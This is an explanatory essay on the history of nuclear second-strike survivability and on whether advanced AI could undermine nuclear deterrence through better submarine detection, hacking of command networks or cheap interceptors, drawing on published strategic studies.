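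In the terms used here, nuclear weapons transformed deterrence. Armies and fleets had deterred attacks mainly by making them look likely to fail, whereas the bomb deterred them by making success pointless. But Brodie argued that this required a guarantee that the country could retaliate after being attacked, which had to be the first step in any security programme. Most later forecasts that deterrence would fail were claims that some technology had broken that guarantee.

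### Bombers on the ground

By the late 1950s many Western commentators thought that having nuclear weapons was enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) answered that the bombers would almost certainly never take off, and that even in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack.

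Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It had to operate affordably and without accidents in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. A bomber with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles has about a one-in-three chance of clearing all five. American bombers at the time spent about 4 per cent of their time in the air, so a surprise attack would have caught nearly all of them on the ground.

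Wohlstetter forecast that the United States might lack the power to deter an attack at critical points in the 1960s. Countermeasures were already in development. The first submarines with Polaris missiles went on patrol in 1960, and Minuteman missiles in underground silos followed in 1962. Wohlstetter had doubted that either would solve the problem, but Soviet submarine hunters made little progress against Polaris. This outcome is consistent with his forecast, because he had also said that deterrence was feasible if the country worked at it, which it did.

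The Soviet threat was also smaller than American analysts feared, and Soviet bombers were more exposed than American ones. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall noted in 1960 that Soviet crews needed six to eight hours just to load their planes, which made them "sitting ducks". So for a few years the United States may have been able to destroy most of the Soviet nuclear force before it could take off, but it did not try. The outcome does not show whether fear of the few weapons that might survive held American leaders back or they simply did not want to start a nuclear war.

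### Missile defence and the warheads built to beat it

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow. American planners worried that a first strike with more accurate Soviet missiles would destroy most American weapons, leaving the defences to stop only the rest.

In 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, commissioned a study called STRAT-X to find forces that would survive an attack. *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall 2018) describes 124 proposals, including missiles on trucks, railcars, barges and the seabed. Only two were for weapons at sea, yet the only one the government developed was a submarine with longer-range missiles, which became Trident.

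By the late 1960s, McNamara's standard for successful deterrence was that American forces should be able to absorb an all-out attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The figures were arbitrary, but they are useful for judging later disputes about vulnerability because McNamara chose them before those disputes began.

The quicker answer to missile defence was to overwhelm it. Engineers put several warheads on each missile, each aimed at a different target, and added decoys. A 1972 treaty and its 1974 amendment limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors each. An American Poseidon submarine typically carried 16 missiles with ten warheads each, so even if every Soviet interceptor destroyed a warhead, 60 from that one submarine would get through. The United States ran its single missile defence site for a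 few months in 1975 and 1976, then closed it.

### The window of vulnerability

The multiple warheads that defeated missile defence then put land-based missiles at risk. When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroyed. A missile with ten warheads could attack five silos, with two warheads aimed at each. The Soviet Union first deployed such missiles in 1974, and by the late 1970s American analysts were warning that it would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with 210 of its own 1,400.

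The early 1980s, before new American missiles arrived, became known as the "window of vulnerability". Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, expected five to seven perilous years, according to *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, a 1981 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The forecast depended on accuracy, which analysts measure by C, the radius within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo when it lands within a distance R, the chance that it fails is ½ raised to the power (R/C)². American intelligence estimated that C was 220 to 280 metres for the new Soviet missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found Soviet flight-test records that gave C as 350 to 400 metres.

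The table applies the formula to the middle of each range and ignores missiles that fail in flight. It assumes an R of 270 metres because, with the American accuracy figure, that value reproduces the 1981 intelligence estimate that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos.

| Accuracy (C) | One warhead destroys the silo | At least one of two does | Silos left out of 1,000 |
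| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 m (American estimate) | 55% | 80% | about 200 |
| 375 m (Soviet tests) | 30% | 51% | about 490 |

An error of 125 metres more than doubles the number of surviving missiles. The Soviet Union first deployed missiles accurate to 220 metres in 1988. Podvig calculates that by 1991 it had barely reached the capability American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

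Even if the American estimate had been right, submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles could still have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value, which comfortably passes McNamara's test. People who worried about the window knew this, but their concern was whether a president would retaliate. Only the land-based missiles were accurate enough to hit Soviet silos, so a president who had lost them could retaliate only against cities. Knowing that the Soviet Union still had enough missiles to destroy American cities in return, the president might do nothing. The argument is coherent, but a Soviet leader would have had to stake the whole country on the president's restraint, just after an attack whose fallout would have killed millions of Americans.

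The countermeasures suggest that Washington did not, in the end, take the danger to its missile silos very seriously. The Carter administration planned to shuttle the new MX missile among thousands of shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which to attack. The government never built the shelters, and from 1986 the Air Force put 50 MX missiles into Minuteman silos, the type considered vulnerable. A commission under the retired general Brent Scowcroft had argued in 1983 for judging missiles, bombers and submarines together, since an attacker would have to destroy all of them.

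The Soviet Union also had a window of vulnerability, since about 40 per cent of its silos were still weakly protected in 1979. It strengthened the others, and from 1985 it deployed the Topol, a truck-mounted missile that could leave its base and hide. Each side read the other's weak points as signs of aggression. Soviet commanders saw from satellite photographs that American silos had thin covers and stood close together, and concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike, according to interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

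### Reagan's shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, studied lasers and interceptors in space that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. They would be based in space so that they could hit a missile in its first few minutes, when it is one large, hot target. Afterwards it may have released ten warheads and dozens of decoys. Above the atmosphere, a balloon decoy and a warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter object.

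The Soviet Union could have responded to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative with measures such as more missiles, more decoys and rockets that finished burning sooner. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's advisers, proposed in 1985 that a defence was worth building only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome it. Wohlstetter had applied much the same cost test to the dispersal of bombers. No design passed Nitze's test, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993. The defence the United States later built is meant to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea.

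Even the perfect missile shield Reagan hoped for would not have ended deterrence as defined here. An enemy whose missiles could not get through would have had no reason to fire them, so deterrence would have changed method again, from punishment to denial.

Large reductions came by treaty instead. The 1991 START I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union presented cuts in nuclear weapons as a way to strengthen "strategic stability" for both sides. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the two governments had competing ideas of stability and used them to advance competing agendas, rather than simply agreeing to leave each other's retaliatory forces alone.

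### Oceans that would become transparent

With silos in doubt, deterrence depended more on submarines, and forecasts that submarines would become obsolete soon followed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published one, *The U.S. Submarine Fleet*, in November 1985. Radar cannot penetrate far into seawater, but a moving submarine disturbs the layers of water around it, which slightly alters the waves on the surface. A satellite with sharp enough radar might detect the pattern. Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, thought this would make submarines visible "possibly by 1990, likely by 1995".

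Some evidence supported the forecast. The National Security Agency had reported that a Soviet radar had already tracked Soviet submarines, and the CIA dissented from an official finding that American ones were safe. Soviet writers also seem to have become more hopeful, a change that McConnell's *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare* dates to the summer of 1982.

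Sceptics expected satellite detection to produce too many false alarms. The Heritage paper argued that ten false alarms for every real submarine would raise the number of warheads needed to attack the fleet from 60 to 300, a small part of the Soviet arsenal. Its own figures imply about 660, which was still only a twentieth of the arsenal. The harder problem was that a submarine would move after a satellite detected it.

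Both dates passed without a breakthrough. In 1992 a Russian official predicted that radar and optical sensors in space would reveal submarines within five to ten years, but they did not. Meanwhile navies made their submarines quieter and gave them longer-range missiles, which enlarged the area an enemy would have to search. Mendenhall also mentions decoys and noisemakers.

Researchers still forecast that submarines will become detectable, but at a later date than earlier forecasts gave. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, judged it likely that submarines would be detectable throughout the oceans by the 2050s. Their estimate combines expert judgements about broad fields of technology, so it is only as good as those judgements. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects the reverse over the next 20 years, because new sensors are easier to install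 and maintain near home, where they protect a country's own submarines, than in distant waters, where they would threaten another country's. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds a real but modest gain only in the use of AI to process sonar, and no serious near-term threat to submarines that are safe today.

### How secure were the retaliatory forces?

This history makes survival look easier than it was. For long periods the United States could find Soviet missile submarines using sound.

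Sound in the ocean travels slowest in a layer between the warm water near the surface and the high-pressure water far below. Sound waves bend back towards this layer, so a noise trapped there can travel hundreds of miles. From the 1950s the US Navy laid lines of underwater microphones to exploit this. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach firing positions. The microphones showed roughly where a submarine was, and aircraft or a quiet American submarine then found and followed it. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* trailed a Soviet one for 44 days without a break. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were following.

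*Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSBA, dates this practice from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, told Moscow how audible its submarines were, and the Soviet navy began making them quieter. It also built submarines whose missiles could reach America from the Arctic. These submarines no longer had to get past American detection and could stay in shallow seas, protected by Soviet ships and aircraft. The American advantage shrank, but in the mid-1980s the admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet was still confident that he knew where each Soviet submarine was.

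Long and Green conclude from this record that retaliatory forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. They do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded. In 1985 Washington set out to develop the means to attack mobile missiles, with the aim of destroying at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. The Soviet Union had 288 Topol mobile missiles by 1990, so destroying three-quarters would have left 72, each with an 800-kiloton warhead more than fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

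The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press take the argument furthest. They hold that survivability has always depended on the state of technology, and that technology is now making it harder to achieve. But they accept the usual view that the later decades of the Cold War were a nuclear stalemate, so they are not claiming that deterrence has already failed unnoticed.

Their case rests on improved accuracy and sensors. Press calculates that two American warheads had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now. Against 100 silos, that cuts the expected survivors from 21 to four. Attack plans used to stop at two warheads per silo because the first explosion could destroy the others as they arrived. Press argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem, and a third warhead per silo would cut the expected survivors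 to about one. A disarming strike against a small arsenal therefore looks more feasible than at any time since the 1950s.

Lieber and Press's argument is weakest on submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no sound technical reason to doubt that American submarines can survive. Success against noisy Soviet boats in narrow waters is little evidence that very quiet ones can be found in the open ocean. It is stronger evidence that Chinese and Russian submarines can be found, because they are easier to detect and have to leave port near American allies.

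Much of the remaining disagreement is about how certain retaliation has to be. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough, and no first strike planned so far has come close to removing that chance. Press notes that other theorists want retaliation to be assured, because deterrence also has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have designed their own forces to meet this stricter standard. China was the main exception for decades, and it is now building a larger and less vulnerable arsenal. Governments may be building more than they need, but their spending is the best available evidence of what they think deterrence requires.

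### What nuclear threats do not deter

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers with small drones. Its security service had smuggled 117 drones into Russia in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near air bases as far away as Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed roughly ten of those. The bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they are also part of Russia's nuclear force.

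Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. That threat seemed to cover this attack, but Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks.

Every other part of deterrence was weak here. Russia had been waging a full-scale invasion of Ukraine for more than three years, so it was already inflicting most of the punishment it could without nuclear weapons. Ukrainian leaders also had good reason to doubt that Russia would use a nuclear weapon over the loss of some bombers, since Russia would have risked losing Chinese support and drawing the United States into the war. The strike left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so its leaders did not have to choose between firing their weapons and losing them.

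Nuclear weapons had failed to deter some conventional attacks before drones became a threat. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Drones did change who can attack strategic bombers on the ground. In 1958, only another superpower seemed able to do so. Sheltering and dispersing the bombers are again the obvious countermeasures.

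The same war offers better evidence of what Russia's nuclear threats do deter. NATO governments sent Ukraine weapons but not combat troops, and for long periods restricted strikes on Russian territory with the missiles they supplied. President Biden said in March 2022 that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Officials rarely state so plainly that fear of escalation is holding them back, though some governments may have had other reasons for staying out. Russia, for its part, has not bombed the depots in Poland through which much of the aid arrives.

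## Could advanced AI end nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence between two states would end if one of them became confident that it could attack the other without suffering a devastating reply. AI will probably not give any state good reason for that confidence against the largest arsenals within the next decade or so. States with only one or two submarines at sea are less safe, and any government could become confident without good reason.

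Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to disarm a nuclear power on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The attacker could find and destroy every enemy weapon, which strategists call a *splendid first strike*. It could disable the command and communications systems that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever weapons were left. It could also do all three imperfectly and hope that together they were enough.

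### Why seawater hides submarines

A missile submarine is about 170 metres long, and a satellite can photograph it in port or on the surface. Once it dives, most sensors can no longer detect it. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), radar gets almost nothing back from a submerged object, and sunlight fades quickly below 30 to 35 metres.

Sound is the remaining way to detect submarines, but only low frequencies travel far under water, and the sea bends and scatters them on the way. Shipping adds noise, and engineers keep making submarines quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other. Warming seas may make detection harder still, since simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) show detection ranges shrinking in most of the areas studied.

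Submarines also move while the enemy searches for them. Suppose a ship's sonar detects every submarine within a fixed distance and makes no mistakes, and the ship needs a time T to sweep a whole patrol area. One sweep is certain to find a stationary submarine, but a moving one may slip into water the ship has already searched, so the chance of finding it within a time t is about 1 − e^(−t/T). That chance is 63 per cent after T, 95 per cent after 3T and 99 per cent after 4.6T. Stefanick uses this simple case to show that chance always plays a part in a search, even if the submarine makes no effort to evade.

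Real sonar makes mistakes. Software searching a large area may test its data for a submarine a million times an hour, and almost every test is on empty water. If it wrongly reported a submarine in one test per million, it would raise 24 false alarms a day. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but cause it to miss the quietest submarines.

### What AI adds to sonar

Passive sonar detects sound without transmitting any. A line of underwater microphones picks up the same sound at slightly different times, and a computer uses the delays to calculate its direction. An operator then looks for the steady tones of a submarine's pumps and turbines among the noise of ships, whales and waves.

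AI can sort far more sensor data than human operators can. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, argued in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but more messy data than people can sort. In an experiment described by Scientific American, researchers recorded cargo ships off California with 28 microphones and trained software on the recordings and the ships' GPS positions. The software then located ships in new recordings very well. But cargo ships are loud and their positions are easy to get, while a navy has few recordings of an enemy's newest submarine on patrol, and the submarine may be almost inaudible in them.

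Suppose AI lets an underwater sensor recognise sounds a quarter as strong as before. If sound weakens with the square of the distance, the sensor's range doubles, say from 5 to 10 kilometres. Stefanick puts the width of the Miyako Strait, one of China's main exits to the Pacific, at about 250 kilometres, so a line of sensors across it would need 13 instead of 25. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Covering 40 million would take about 130,000 sensors instead of 510,000, still far more than anyone could maintain and protect. If the submarines also became four times quieter, the sensors' range would fall back to 5 kilometres in both places.

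More computing power cannot remove every limit on tracking. Tracking software joins separate detections into a path, and when there are too many false alarms it joins the wrong ones. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracker can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. The threshold differs from system to system. AI can reduce false alarms, but an enemy can add more with decoys and jamming.

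The sensors also have to transmit their detections. Underwater signals are slow and short-range, so a large network needs relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Even after a detection, the submarine can use the time before a weapon arrives to hide again.

### Satellites, lasers and magnetometers

Eli Sanchez, a researcher at MIT, published the most systematic recent assessment in *International Security* in 2026. Sanchez's earlier *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a nuclear-powered missile submarine) sets out the reasoning for each technology.

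Sanchez thinks that quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very weak magnetic fields, would not help much because they do not address what limits detection now. Sanchez rejects advanced acoustic sensors for the same reason. One limit on magnetic detection is that the distortion a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so a magnetometer a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. If today's detector works at 500 metres, the new one would work at 5 kilometres at best, and natural magnetic noise would reduce that. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) suggests that rows of such instruments along a coast could keep submarines away from it, which is a much smaller task than searching an ocean.

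Space-based sensors and lidar, which measures reflected laser light, address the right problem, but Sanchez objects that they would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. Suppose that in very clear water a laser beam loses 63 per cent of its strength every 40 metres. Light returning from a submarine 100 metres down has travelled 200 metres through water, so about one part in 150 remains. At a depth of 200 metres, one part in 22,000 remains, and at 300 metres, one in 3 million. Every extra 100 metres of depth weakens the returning light by another factor of 150, and diving that much deeper takes the submarine almost no effort.

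Satellite radar, the basis of the 1980s forecasts, can pick up a submarine's surface wake in some conditions. But the wake is much weaker when a submarine is slow and deep, as missile submarines are on patrol. Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably find them in the open ocean.

That leaves AI-assisted passive sonar, where Sanchez expects steady improvement instead of a breakthrough. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, but that judgement rests on unclassified work, and navies keep their best results secret. Sanchez also treats AI as a tool for analysing sound, whereas an AI system that could do physics and engineering research might invent a sensor nobody has considered.

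China is trying to build the nearest thing to a transparent sea. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a planned network of seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with AI combining the data in what Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Much of it is still being researched or prototyped. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent, because communicating under water is so difficult, but sees a growing threat to American attack submarines near Taiwan. Such a network would also protect China's own missile submarines, which stay close to home.

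### The chance of destroying every submarine

An attacker has to destroy all the submarines. If it finds and destroys each of N submarines with probability p, and its success against one does not affect the others, it destroys them all with probability p^N, which falls quickly as N grows.

| Chance against each submarine | 1 at sea | 4 at sea | 10 at sea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
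| 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Some Chinese articles claim that an AI system can cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI doubt this, because the system would need several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the claim were true, an attack on ten submarines would have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. According to Winter-Levy, each submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

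The last two columns do not apply to every country. Britain and France usually each have one missile submarine on patrol, and the others are in port, where an enemy can find them. N is therefore 1 for them, so a better sensor threatens them much sooner than it threatens the United States, which usually has eight or more at sea.

The formula also assumes that each submarine's fate is independent of the others', but one event could expose them all. An attacker might steal the patrol plans, break into the communications network, or discover a flaw shared by every submarine of the same class. If such a breakthrough happens with probability q and reveals every submarine, the chance of destroying them all becomes q + (1 − q)p^N.

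If an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines independently, it destroys all ten only 3 per cent of the time. Better sensors that raise the chance against each submarine to 80 per cent raise the chance of destroying all ten to 11 per cent. If the attacker keeps its old sensors but has a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough that works against every submarine at once, it destroys all ten 22 per cent of the time.

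The danger is greater than the 22 per cent figure suggests, because the attacker can hold off unless it obtains the patrol plans, which would make its chances much higher. The defender may not know that anything has leaked, just as the US Navy took years to discover the Walker spy ring.

AI probably threatens submarines more through hacking or codebreaking than through sonar analysis, because one breach could expose many submarines at once. The defender can also protect the whole fleet at once with a new decoy or a change of codes. Submarines on patrol can receive orders without transmitting, which limits what an intruder can learn. As the Scowcroft commission argued in 1983, an attacker would have to destroy the land-based missiles and bombers as well.

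### Trucks, command networks and interceptors

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and nets. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there is plenty of material to train software on.

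The longer an attack takes to arrive after a missile truck is seen, the harder the truck is to hit. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 27 kilometres of where a satellite last saw it 40 minutes ago. If one warhead destroys trucks within 3 kilometres, covering that area takes about 80 warheads. If satellites watch continuously and missiles arrive in ten minutes, the truck can travel only 7 kilometres and five warheads are enough. Doubling the truck's speed raises the number to 20. These figures are invented and ignore that trucks mostly stay on roads, but they show why Winter-Levy counts faster driving as a useful countermeasure. Lalwani adds nets over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites.

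None of this protects a mobile launcher that is still in its garrison. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. He notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from close offshore could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a response.

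The attacker's second route is to block the launch order. More than 150 systems make up the American nuclear command network, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible threat to these networks and the hardest to judge from outside. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the target might take the test for the start of an attack. Winter-Levy thinks hacking could mainly give the attacker more time to hunt for missile trucks and submarines.

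Silencing a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to trigger retaliation if it detected that the leadership was dead.

Missile defence would have to stop any surviving weapons. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the misses are independent, firing four at each warhead would stop it 96 per cent of the time, but the 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads. One surviving submarine could fire many more.

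Reagan's missile-defence programme included the idea of putting interceptors in orbit, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. According to the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 affordable. That many would stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. Russia and China each have far more missiles than that, although perhaps not after a successful first strike. An attacker would also have to worry about weapons that do not fly, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

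### What a large lead in AI could buy

Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could end deterrence. Pimpale's mainly economic argument is that deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike was too expensive, not because physics ruled it out. With interceptors at $10 million each and missiles at $1 million, defence fails the cost test that Nitze proposed in 1985. If the leading country used AI to automate most of its design, testing and paperwork, its interceptors might cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. Each missile the rival added would then cost ten times as much as the interceptor built to stop it.

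On this view, the country leading in AI could build radar satellites, laser satellites, underwater drones and interceptors at the same time by the mid-2030s. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike. Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

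Pimpale's own cost figures do not fully support a tenfold saving. They come from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production and launch. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by 70 to 80 per cent.

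Pimpale answers that components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. This is a good argument for equipment made in small numbers. But a production run of 100,000 interceptors would already spread the design cost thinly, and most of the remaining cost would be for materials, factory work and launches.

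The plan is weakest on submarines. It relies on radar and laser satellites to find them and on drones to follow them. Sanchez considers these satellite technologies the least plausible. Stefanick doubts the drones, because they would have to match a submarine's speed and endurance, and communicating could reveal their position.

Pimpale's timetable, which assumes that AI systems will handle multi-day software tasks by the early 2030s, may be too slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models can already complete half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

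Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI also use a submarine example to illustrate faster research, with undersea sensing advancing ten times faster than planners expect. They warn that no government has the structures or experience to cope with a century of military science every decade. Their example speeds up sensing but not quieting, decoys or tactics. If AI speeds up research on finding and hiding submarines equally, the balance may hardly change, although one side may be able to use its results sooner. A navy can install new sonar software in weeks, but it keeps a submarine's hull and reactor for about 40 years. Research also has to wait for sea trials, and Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the pace however capable the AI became.

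A sudden advance in AI would threaten some nuclear states more than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China will keep its deterrent even if the United States wins the AI race, because China has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI industry, and the post predicts that its deterrent will mostly buy time. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on others.

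### How the defender could respond

Many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and an army can build decoy launchers from plywood. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that the defender only has to make the attacker unsure and does not have to match its technology.

Stefanick argues that new sensors mostly protect submarines near home, partly by considering a race between two searches. An enemy submarine looks for a missile submarine while seabed sensors listen for the enemy. If the hunter would need ten days on average to find its target and the sensors two days to find the hunter, their rates are 0.1 and 0.5 a day. The chance that the sensors succeed first is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent. The defender can raise this chance by adding sensors. A missile submarine can also deliberately sail past its own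 side's sensors so that they detect anything following it.

Countermeasures work only if the defender gets them into service in time. Winter-Levy and Pimpale both treat the central question as whether the leader can turn AI progress into weapons faster than its rival can adapt. Winter-Levy points out that some advances would be easy to see. Thousands of new satellites, for example, would take years to build and could not be hidden. But a country that used AI to extract more information from data it already had could gain an advantage without its rival noticing.

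### What a leader would have to believe

How well a first strike would have to work to end deterrence is a political question. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The American government has long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view called *damage limitation*. On that view, AI could matter without making a strike perfect. A president who expected to lose fewer cities might take more risks in a crisis, and an enemy who knew this might give way sooner.

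Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would probably ask how anyone knew that the system was right. The United States could test it on its own submarines, but even if it found them 100 times out of 100, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one of ten enemy submarines survived. The tests would also be weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who was trying to fool it.

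A report that a system has located every enemy submarine deserves extra suspicion because the system would have made a great many attempts. Suppose it does locate them all in one week out of 20, but in one in 20 of the other weeks it mistakes a decoy for the last submarine and wrongly reports success. It would give a false report in only about 5 per cent of weeks, but about half of its reports of success would be wrong.

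Leaders may rely too much on AI in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recounts that in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents both stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control does not solve the problem, because a president who makes that decision using an AI system's map of enemy weapons still depends on the map being accurate.

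Past restraint offers some reassurance. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this restraint partly to moral and political limits, including a belief that the public would not accept such an attack, and expects similar limits to persist after a technical breakthrough.

### Acting on a false belief

A government could start a nuclear war by wrongly believing that its own first strike would work, or by wrongly fearing an enemy's. The fear is probably the more likely danger, because a state can feel it before any new weapon exists. Pimpale expects governments to react before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors. They could enlarge their arsenals, or plan to launch as soon as their radars showed an incoming attack.

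In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider more extreme responses. A government that feared assassination by drone might give more officers the authority to launch. Others might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might hide a large stockpile somewhere remote and threaten to detonate it in place, relying on the damage to the world's climate, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures would all make the threat of retaliation harder to remove, but they would also raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

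Deterrence could also survive but protect less. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, where they back opposite sides without fighting each other directly. They think a state with a large lead in AI might win more of these wars. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that such a state could press a nuclear rival with a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. The strategy's weakness is that nobody can predict which demand a frightened leader would go to nuclear war over.

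### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, proposed stopping any state from getting such a lead. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state would hold back from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might hack it first and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the proposal starts from the idea that the approach of superintelligence could open windows for a disarming strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry that a state might lose control of its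 own AI.

A threat against an AI project is harder to make work than a nuclear threat. The rival making it first has to know how far the project has got, and much of the progress is in software, which satellites can't photograph. A government could also hide the hardware, perhaps on the seabed, where it would be as hard to detect as a submarine.

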